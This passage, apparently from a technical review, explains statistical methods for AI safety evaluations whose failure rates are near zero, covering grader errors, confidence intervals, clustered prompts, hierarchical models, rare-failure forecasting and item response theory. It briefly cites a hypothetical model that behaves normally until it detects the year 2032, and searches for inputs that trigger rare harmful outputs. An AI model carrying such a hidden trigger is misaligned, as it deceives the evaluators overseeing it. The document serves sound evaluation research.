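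In interviews, Rater C said they gave a high rating only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings produces a number that none of them would endorse.

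Restricted range also contributes to these low coefficients. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 can't agree with anyone about which responses are better, whatever the reason for the 2s. Rater C's averages on the two harm scales, 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5, were also close to the maximum. But if a narrow range were the only cause, the differences between raters would be small. On boundaries, Raters A and C differed by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale, too much to dismiss as an effect of the statistic. The interviews make the researchers' explanation convincing for boundaries. The evidence is weaker for the harm scales, where the gaps were smaller and the scores more tightly bunched.

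VERA-MH avoided this dispute because its rubric counts a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal. It also split the ratings into specific questions, most of them yes or no, and used the four counsellors and therapists who had best matched an expert's ratings in training. These choices probably help explain why its clinicians agreed so much more. They make grading consistent, but psychiatrists who reject the rule about reminders could still reject the scores.

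How to fix low agreement therefore depends on its cause. If graders overlook things, more training or a second reading may help. If they disagree about the standard, the evaluator has to choose one standard and defend it, or report a separate pass rate for each.

### How grading errors swamp a low failure rate

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 1% of them are unsafe. The grader catches 90% of unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). It flags 90 of the 100 unsafe responses and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. The observed failure rate is 1.89%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged responses are safe.

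This grader is right 98.9% of the time, but a program that labelled every response safe would be right 99% of the time. Accuracy is therefore no better than raw agreement for judging a grader.

Because of false alarms, even a perfectly safe model would be expected to score only 99% with this grader. False alarms also make differences between models look proportionally smaller. Doubling the true failure rate from 1% to 2% would raise the observed rate from 1.89% to 2.78%, an increase of less than half.

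Real graders can be worse. In the VERA-MH validation, GPT-4o rated as harmful 53 of the 868 cases (about 6%) that an individual clinician had rated best practice or suboptimal. It chose one of those milder ratings in 61 of the 322 cases (about 19%) where a clinician saw high potential for harm. Some of these mismatches reflect disagreement among the clinicians, so they overstate the grader's errors. Taken at face value, though, these rates would turn a true failure rate of 1% into an observed rate of about 7%.

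If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests in medicine:

true failure rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or exactly 1%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the false-alarm rate, and a small error in it matters a great deal. Suppose people check the grader on 200 responses known to be safe. The true false-alarm rate of 1% should produce two false alarms, but any number from zero to four would be unremarkable:

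| False alarms among 200 safe responses | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10% |
| 1 | 1.55% |
| 2 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.44% |
| 4 | −0.13% |

The last value is impossible, and replacing it with zero would only hide the problem. Errors in sensitivity affect the corrected rate less here. If the evaluator wrongly estimated sensitivity at 80%, the corrected rate would be 1.13%. To estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 10,000 safe responses, as many as the model gave.

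The formula also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new responses as on the checked ones. A grader checked on blatant failures from an old model may miss a much larger share of a new model's subtle failures.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader using a random sample of the responses under evaluation, so it doesn't have to borrow error rates from other material. People label the sample, and the estimate is

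failure rate = grader's rate on all responses + average of (human label − grader's label) in the sample

with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If people label 500 of the 10,000 responses and find five false alarms and one missed failure, the average difference is −4 ÷ 500, or −0.8 points. The corrected rate is 1.89 − 0.8, or about 1.1%.

If the human labels are right, the correction removes the grader's bias on average, but the corrected estimate may still be imprecise. Its standard error here is about 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.44 from the 500 human labels alone. The grader makes slightly more errors than there are failures, so giving its labels full weight adds noise.

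A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the standard error falls to about 0.34 points, which would take more than 800 human labels to reach without the grader. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and automatic labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that ρ² should be at least 0.4 for a grader to be worthwhile, and that a grader with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

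A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has a ρ² of 0.80 when half the responses are unsafe. Its ρ² falls to 0.42, which is barely enough, when 1% are unsafe, and to 0.07 when 0.1% are. A grader can therefore become useless for estimating the failure rate only because the model has become safer.

Researchers often show that a grader agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its scores as if they were human ratings. Arawjo also simulated this practice and found that it produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", and for kappa on pass/fail labels the risk never disappeared. In one demonstration, a real grader with "substantial agreement" led to a highly significant but false finding, even though the hypothetical researchers had combined several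 graders and checked them on a separate validation set.

Agreement coefficients miss this risk because they don't show whether the grader's errors favour one model. Suppose models A and B both fail 1% of the time and the grader catches 90% of each model's failures. It wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses but 2% of B's, perhaps because B discusses the danger at length while refusing. The observed failure rates are 1.89% and 2.88%. With 10,000 responses from each model, the gap is 4.6 standard errors, so a significance test would strongly indicate a difference even though the true failure rates are equal. Collecting more responses would make the false result look more certain. On a balanced validation set, the same grader would have a kappa of nearly 0.9.

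Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections to nine standard tests. It requires at least 15 human labels, but 15 is far too few to measure rare failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 15 responses has an 86% chance of containing no failures. To compare two models, evaluators should label a sample of responses from each, because one shared correction would not remove the bias in this example.

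### Choosing which responses people should read

A random sample wastes most of the human effort when 99% of responses are safe. It is usually better to oversample suspected failures and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose people can read 1,000 of the same 10,000 responses. They read all 189 that the grader flagged and a random 811 of the 9,811 that it passed. Of the flagged responses, 90 are unsafe. Among the 811, they find one failure that the grader missed. Each of the 811 represents 9,811 ÷ 811, or about 12.1, passed responses, so the estimated number of failures is 90 + 12.1, or about 102, which is 1.02% of all responses.

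The standard error of this estimate is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a random sample of 1,000. It is smaller because the flagged failures are counted exactly, so the only uncertainty is about how many failures the grader missed.

Without the weights, the estimates would be badly wrong. People found 91 failures in the 1,000 sampled responses, so the unweighted failure rate is 9.1%, nine times the true rate. The grader would also appear to catch 99% of failures (90 of 91), when the weighted figure is 88% (90 of 102). Unweighted kappas and false-alarm rates from such a sample also describe only the sample, not the model's responses as a whole.

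The random sample of passed responses is just as necessary. Without it, people would only correct false alarms, so the estimated failure rate could only go down. Even if the sample contains no missed failures, the remaining passed responses may contain some, so the evaluator should report an upper limit for them.

Besides responses the grader flagged, evaluators can oversample responses on which two automatic graders disagree, long responses that passed, or responses that passed in the harm areas where a mistake would do the most damage, as long as they record the probability of selecting each response. In the example with two graders at the start of this section, at least one grader labeled 30 of the 1,000 responses unsafe. Experts could read all 30 and a random sample of the other 970 without seeing the graders' labels. Their judgments would show which grader was right on the 25 disagreements,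 which none of the agreement coefficients can show.

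## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

A test near the ceiling often finds only a few failures, such as 2 unsafe responses in 400. The pass rate is then 99.5%, but another 400 responses could easily contain no failures, or five. A confidence interval shows which true failure rates are compatible with the count. The interval doesn't depend on differences between models, so it still works when every model tested scores about the same. The calculations below assume correct labels, so grading errors would add to the uncertainty.

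### Intervals for 2 failures in 400

The ordinary 95% interval is the observed failure rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which people often round to two:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 2 failures in 400, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.2% to 1.2%. A failure rate can't be negative, and raising the lower limit to zero would still leave the upper limit too low. The formula assumes equal uncertainty in both directions, but the true rate can be at most 0.5 points below the observed 0.5% and could be much further above it. With one, two or three failures, the lower limit is negative on any test of 14 or more items.

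Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the standard error that each possible true rate P would produce. It keeps every P for which the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. With 2 observed failures, its upper limit is the true rate at which 2 or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 2 or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

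Bayesian intervals start from a prior distribution for the failure rate and update it with the data. The Jeffreys interval uses a Beta(½, ½) prior, so x failures in n responses give a Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½) distribution, and the limits are its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1).

| Method | 2 failures in 400 | No failures in 300 |
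|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.19% to 1.19% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.14% to 1.80% | 0% to 1.26% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 1.79% | 0% to 1.22% |
| Jeffreys | 0.10% to 1.59% | 0% to 0.83% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.15% to 1.79% | 0.01% to 1.22% |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate over many repeated tests. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the ordinary 95% interval from 400 responses has only 86% coverage. Nearly all of its misses come from tests with no failures, where the interval contains only zero. Wilson's interval has 95% coverage in this case, and the Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals have 98%.

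### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. If the true failure rate is P and the responses are independent, the chance of no failures in n responses is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − P) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so P ≈ 3/n. If there are no failures in 300 responses, the upper bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 responses with no failures. With one, two or three failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8.

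This bound is one-sided. The intervals in the table are two-sided and allow only 2.5% for error at each end, which is why the Clopper–Pearson limit is 1.22%. The Jeffreys limit is about a third lower because its prior has roughly the weight of half a failure, while the uniform prior has the weight of a whole one. When there are no failures, an evaluator could make a model look safer by choosing the prior after seeing the result. Clopper–Pearson or the rule of three is a good default for safety claims because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

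A plan that requires 300 responses without a failure will also often reject models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures can support the same bound and reject fewer such models.

### Advice for language-model evaluations

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. He recommends publishing a standard error with every score and using it to compute the usual confidence interval. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

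Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this advice fails on small tests. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average as normally distributed. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which did much better, and consider Clopper–Pearson unnecessarily wide. The bootstrap also did badly. On a test with no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, because resampling a set of passes produces only passes.

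The ordinary interval contains the true rate 92.5% of the time on average across pass rates from 0 to 100%, but only 63% of the time when a model fails 1% of requests and the interval is based on 100 responses. The highest fixed pass rate in the simulations was 95%, so they understate the problem for many safety tests.

Bowyer and colleagues criticize Miller, but they agree with him that the normal approximation is acceptable for tests with thousands of questions. When scores are near the maximum, however, its reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of questions. If a model fails on average once in 5,000 requests, a test of 5,000 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the confidence interval from the normal approximation has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size that is always large enough, and this example supports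 their decision.

Arawjo's later simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items support the criticism of the bootstrap. He warns researchers against using bootstrap intervals for tests that small.

### Ten replies to each of 100 prompts

All these intervals assume independent responses. Suppose an evaluator sends each of 100 prompts to a model ten times and finds 20 failures in the 1,000 replies. If the model failed once on each of 20 prompts, the replies behave much like independent trials. But if it failed all ten times on two prompts, the evaluator has learned only that 2 of the 100 prompts cause failures, and the nine repeats of each prompt added no information.

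| Pattern of failures | Failure rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts fail once each | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% (20 in 1,000) |
| 2 prompts fail every time | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% (2 in 100) |

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 100 prompts with ten replies each:

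| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The same thing happens when an evaluator writes many variants of one request or translates it into several languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between scores from the same group. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

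Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect on real results from mathematics problems generated from templates, with a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

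Resampling whole templates raised the coverage to only 85%, because ten templates contain too little information about how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other problems in advance and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93 and 98% on the concentrated tests. The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%. Safety evaluators may have the same problem if they count a prompt as a failure when any of several replies is unsafe. The mathematics scores were also far from the maximum, so the study doesn't show how the correction performs when failures are rare.

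Sampling several replies to each prompt is still useful. Miller shows that it reduces the variance from the model's randomness, but not the variance from the choice of questions. He advises against reducing that randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's replies are, because this can also bias the score. The bias could be dangerous near the ceiling, because a model that gives an unsafe reply to each prompt 5% of the time under normal settings might pass every prompt at a temperature of zero, and the evaluator would report no failures.

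### Which prompts does the bound cover?

If all 1,000 replies to the 100 prompts are safe, every prompt has the same result, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the data, and the clustered standard error is also zero. The evaluator has to decide which population of prompts the bound should describe.

For these 100 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The bound applies only to the model's average failure rate on these prompts. It holds even if some prompts are much riskier than others, as long as repeated replies to a prompt are independent.

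For similar prompts, the safe upper bound on the failure rate is 3/100, or 3%. The model might always fail on a small share of prompts that the test missed, and asking the other prompts ten times would not reveal this. If ρ were known to be 0.5, the effective sample size of 182 would give a bound of about 1.6%. Even the 3% bound depends on the 100 prompts being a random sample of the larger population. Miller's assumption of an unseen population of questions is useful, but most safety prompts come from a few people who wrote what occurred to them.

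Neither number bounds the failure rate in real use, because users send different requests and some keep trying until something works. An evaluator could get a bound for ordinary use by grading a random sample of actual conversations, but that sample would be of little use for estimating how often attacks invented later would succeed. If a model has been trained to refuse the test prompts, reusing them no longer gives a bound even for similar prompts, because they are no longer a fair sample of what the model might face.

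### Hierarchical models

Many evaluations have several layers, with replies to prompts, prompts within harm areas and several models answering all of them. A hierarchical model estimates the layers together. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model fails a prompt are

overall level + model effect + harm-area effect + prompt effect

The analyst assumes that the effects in each layer vary around zero and estimates how much they vary. The estimate for a harm area with little data is then based partly on data from the other areas, an approach statisticians call partial pooling.

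The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has published free software for this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian hierarchical models especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It argues that conventional t-tests require averaging the data first, which discards information about variation within each layer.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests in each of five harm areas and fails 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 of them. Suppose also that the hierarchical model's prior is centered on a 1% failure rate and has the same weight as 100 earlier responses. The estimated failure rate is then 1 in 200, or 0.5%, for each of the first four areas and 6 in 200, or 3%, for the last, instead of the observed 5%. The lower estimate for the last area is sensible if the five failures were partly bad luck. But if the developer forgot to train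 the model on that kind of harm, 3% understates a real problem. Five areas also provide little evidence about how strongly to pool them, so the estimates depend largely on the prior. An evaluator using such a model should publish the raw count for each area beside the estimate.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a simpler hierarchical model for grouped questions, in which each group has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. On small simulated tests, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, while the ordinary and clustered standard errors both failed. However, they generated the data from the same model they used to analyze it, with the same assumption about how much groups differ. In a typical simulated test, ρ was about 0.6. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real safety data may not satisfy them.

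A follow-up study with the HiBayES software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This is encouraging, but a strong prior would also make estimates stable, even if the prior was wrong.

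### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same prompts, the items that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is safer. Suppose model A alone fails 8 items and model B alone fails 3. If the models were equally safe, each of these 11 items would be equally likely to go either way, like 11 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

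p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) ÷ 2¹¹ = 0.23

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. A p-value of 0.23 is weak evidence of a difference, even though A has five more failures than B. Miller also recommends comparing models item by item, but with a normal approximation. On a test of 400 items, his method gives p = 0.13 for the same data. The exact test is somewhat conservative because the count can take only whole values, so a reasonable p-value lies between the two. Both are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if the models' results differ on at least six items, and with exactly six, the same model must fail all of them.

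Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian paired method, but Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because too few of its random draws fit the data closely. The method draws 10,000 pairs of possible pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, then gives more weight to those that fit the data. If both models pass about 99.5% of 400 items, only two or three of the 10,000 pairs will have both rates above 98.5%, so the result depends on those few pairs. Evaluators with near-perfect scores should use the exact test, or a Bayesian method that concentrates its draws on pass rates that fit the data.

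*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two scores only when their 95% intervals don't overlap. For independent scores with equal standard errors, this rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference requires 2.8. The rule avoids false claims of superiority but misses many real differences, and a developer could misuse it to argue that a new model is no less safe than the old one.

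### How many responses a comparison needs

For two independent sets of responses, the number needed from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] ÷ (P₁ − P₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a pass rate of 99.0% from one of 99.5% requires n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0050) ÷ 0.005², or about 4,700 responses per model.

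Using the same prompts for both models can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other one, about 1,600 prompts are enough. If the models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number. Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where the goal is to detect a gap of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 independent responses per model, an evaluator could reliably tell a failure rate of 1% from one of about 2.7%, but not from one of 2%.

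### Choosing a statistical model for bounded scores

If each prompt has several pass/fail replies, the beta-binomial is a natural model because it lets each prompt have its own failure probability. The variance of the number of failures in m replies to a prompt is mP(1 − P) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where P is the mean failure probability and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. This is the ordinary binomial variance times the design effect. A plain binomial is enough when every reply comes from a different, unrelated prompt.

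Ratings from 1 to 5 call for an ordinal model. It assumes a continuous quality behind each rating and estimates the points at which one rating changes to the next, so the step from 5 to 4 need not equal the step from 2 to 1. When scores are near the maximum, some ratings may never occur, and the analyst may have to merge them with neighbouring ratings.

*Don't Pass@k* estimates the probability of each rating with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and gives an interval for any weighted average. The prior matters more here than for pass/fail scores. Suppose all 100 replies get the highest of five possible ratings. With a uniform prior, the estimated share of lower ratings is 4 in 105, or 3.8%. If the evaluator first reduces the ratings to "top" and "not top", the estimate under a uniform prior drops to 1 in 102, or 1%, solely because there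 are fewer categories.

A zero-one-inflated beta model suits continuous scores between 0 and 1 when many are exactly 0 or 1, such as Shah and colleagues' scores for clinical notes. The model estimates the chance of a perfect score, the chance of a zero, and the distribution of the scores in between. It is a poor choice for pass rates because it would treat 10 safe replies out of 10 and 1,000 out of 1,000 as the same perfect score.

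The Tobit model assumes that some true values lie beyond the measurement limit and are recorded as the limit itself. That assumption is reasonable when testers try to wear down an AI model's refusals over a conversation and give up after 50 messages. An AI model that is still refusing at that point might have lasted for 60 messages or 600, so a recorded score of 50 means at least 50.

A count of failures has no hidden values below zero, and no pass rate exceeds 100%. Yet if 60% of models had perfect scores and the hidden scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, a Tobit model would put the mean hidden score at 101%. An analyst may reasonably believe that models with perfect scores differ in how well they would resist harder requests, but that is a claim about an underlying ability. The test contains no data above the maximum, so the size of the differences there would come from the assumed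 normal distribution.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass/fail count treats all safe replies alike, even if one prompt had a 2% chance of an unsafe reply and another had a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they estimate how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

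The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. At these thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

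They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests per substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of replies.

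The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts was wrong by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 1,000. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are worse for safety because they make a model look less risky than it is.

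These forecasts can indicate a problem when the test has found no failures, which the rule of three cannot do. But they are much weaker than an upper bound. They depend on ten data points, so a different sample of prompts can change them considerably, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The method also assumes that deployment prompts follow the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who, unlike real ones, don't adapt to the model's replies.

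*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared other ways to estimate very small probabilities in small language models. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and then ordinary random sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, then gives each one less weight to correct for the search. If the search makes a type of input 100,000 times more common than normal, each input of that type counts as 1/100,000 of an ordinary one. The models had only one to four layers, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems. A search can also miss a whole type of dangerous input, and then the estimate will be too low.

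In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained that rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, even an accurate estimate of its failure rate in everyday use would be close to zero.

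## Whether item response theory can separate models at the top

Two models that each fail one request in 100 have the same pass rate, but item response theory (IRT) can give them different ability estimates because its estimates can also depend on which request each model failed. IRT could in principle rank models whose pass rates are all close to 100%, but the ranking is reliable only if the test contains items that those models have a real chance of failing.

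### Test information

An item is most informative when its result is hard to predict. If a model has a 99.9% chance of passing, seeing it pass is almost no evidence about its ability. In the two-parameter formula, where P is the chance of passing and a is the item's discrimination, the information in a test at a given ability is

I = sum over all items of a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is approximately 1/√I.

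Suppose a test has 100 easy items, all with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = −4. A model with an ability of 0 passes each item with probability 0.982, so the test information is 100 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 1.77, and the standard error is 0.75. A model with an ability of 2 passes each item with probability 0.9975, so the test information falls to 0.25 and the standard error rises to about 2.0, as large as the difference in ability between the two models.

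Adding 20 harder items with b = 2 raises the total information to 5.25 and lowers the standard error to 0.44. The model with ability 2 has an even chance of passing each new item, so each adds 0.25 to the information. Reaching the same precision with easy items alone would take about 2,100 of them.

By contrast, the error in the pass rate falls as ability rises. On the 100 easy items, it is 1.3 percentage points for the model with ability 0 and 0.5 points for the model with ability 2.

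### What ability does a perfect score imply?

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the ability that makes the observed responses most probable. The probability of passing all 100 easy items is 16% at an ability of 0, 78% at 2 and 97% at 4. This probability keeps rising towards 100% as ability increases, so a model that passes them all has no finite estimate. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) describes the same problem at the start of an adaptive test, when all the responses so far may be in the most extreme category. Its solution is to use a different estimation method until the responses vary. A very safe model might pass every item, in which case its responses would never vary.

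A prior distribution for ability makes the estimate finite. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, the most probable ability θ satisfies

θ/σ² = sum over all items of a(x − P)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a perfect score on the easy items, the right-hand side is 100(1 − P). If σ is 1, the solution is θ = 0.81.

Warm's weighted likelihood is another option. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* explains that this method removes the largest part of the bias in maximum likelihood estimates. In the two-parameter case, it multiplies the likelihood by √I, where I is the test information, which favours abilities that the test measures well. For identical items, this is the same as adding half a pass and half a failure. A perfect score on 100 items then counts as 100.5 passes out of 101.

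| Method | Estimated ability for 100 passes out of 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | undefined |
| Normal prior, SD 1 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| Normal prior, SD 3 | 2.07 | 1.7 |

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives the real example of a five-item test on which 298 of 1,000 people answered everything correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ability estimate for those 298 people was 0.67 using the average of the posterior distribution, 0.75 using its peak, and 1 using maximum likelihood. Their responses were identical, so the differences come entirely from the method. The paper advises flagging maximum likelihood estimates for perfect scores instead of reporting them.

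*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses Warm's method because it gives finite estimates for very weak and very strong models. This is a good practical reason, but a finite estimate can still be very imprecise. A perfect score on the 100 easy items supports a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the ability is probably above about −0.5.

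### Abilities from 1.19 to 6.06

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula separately to each of their six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, and their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers conclude that IRT can distinguish models that the pass rate cannot. For example, they say models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% appear similarly safe but can differ by nearly five units of ability.

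The pass rates already show that those two models differ, since they correspond to 43 failures and one failure on 1,000 items. Converting these rates to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8 units, without fitting any IRT model. Much of the apparent gain in resolution therefore comes from a scale that stretches differences near 100%. The order of the models hardly changes, since the rank correlation between ability and pass rate was at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

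The five-unit gap also does not equal five standard deviations of the model pool. Under the researchers' normal prior, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, only 12% of models would have abilities above 1.19, but at least 87% do in the fitted results. The size of the gap depends on how the software sets the scale, so the failure counts are easier to interpret.

Neighbouring models are much harder to separate than the two extremes. A model with one failure in 1,000 and another with three differ by 1.1 in log-odds, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2. Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of an ability estimate but don't report standard errors for individual models.

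Their formula needs care near the ceiling because it includes the prior. With a prior SD of 1, it is 1/√(1 + I), which can't exceed 1 even for a test with no items. For the model at 2 in the earlier example, it gives 0.90, while the responses alone give 2.0. Nearly all of that apparent precision comes from the assumption that models have abilities near 0. An evaluator who uses a prior should therefore also report the test information.

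A wide spread of ability estimates doesn't show that item response theory can separate the top models, because the spread includes estimation error. If true abilities have an SD of 0.5 and the standard error is 2, maximum likelihood estimates will have an SD of about 2.1. A prior reduces this inflation by pulling the estimates together, but the remaining spread is still partly error.

### How IRT breaks ties

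A test of 1,000 items has only 50 possible pass rates above 95%, so some of the 67 models must have the same one. In the two-parameter formula, the ability estimate for a given set of items depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items a model passed. Failing an easy item therefore lowers the estimate by the same amount as failing a difficult item with the same discrimination.

Suppose one of the 100 easy items has a discrimination of 0.5, another has 2, and the rest still have 1. One model fails only the first of these items and another fails only the second. Both pass 99% of the items, but with a prior SD of 1, their estimated abilities are 0.56 and −0.06. The gap of 0.62 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9. If the true discriminations were equal, both models would have an ability of 0.32.

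IRT can therefore produce a finer ranking, but this doesn't show that the order would hold with new items or a new run. In a related test, Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten models, fitted the item parameters to the others, and checked whether a small set of items could reproduce the held-out models' ranking by pass rate on the full benchmark. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits.

On Anthropic Red Team, 51 adaptively chosen items gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, and 51 random items gave 0.78. If all the models had the same failure rate and failed independently, the correlation for random items would be about 0.23. The models therefore differ, and some of the differences are probably near the top, because on average almost nine of the ten held-out models would have pass rates above 95%.

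However, the short and full tests use the same replies, so a lucky refusal raises a model's score on both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that when replies to Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, were collected again, hosted models got a different verdict on a median of 2.8% of items, which is more than half the distance between 95% and 100%.

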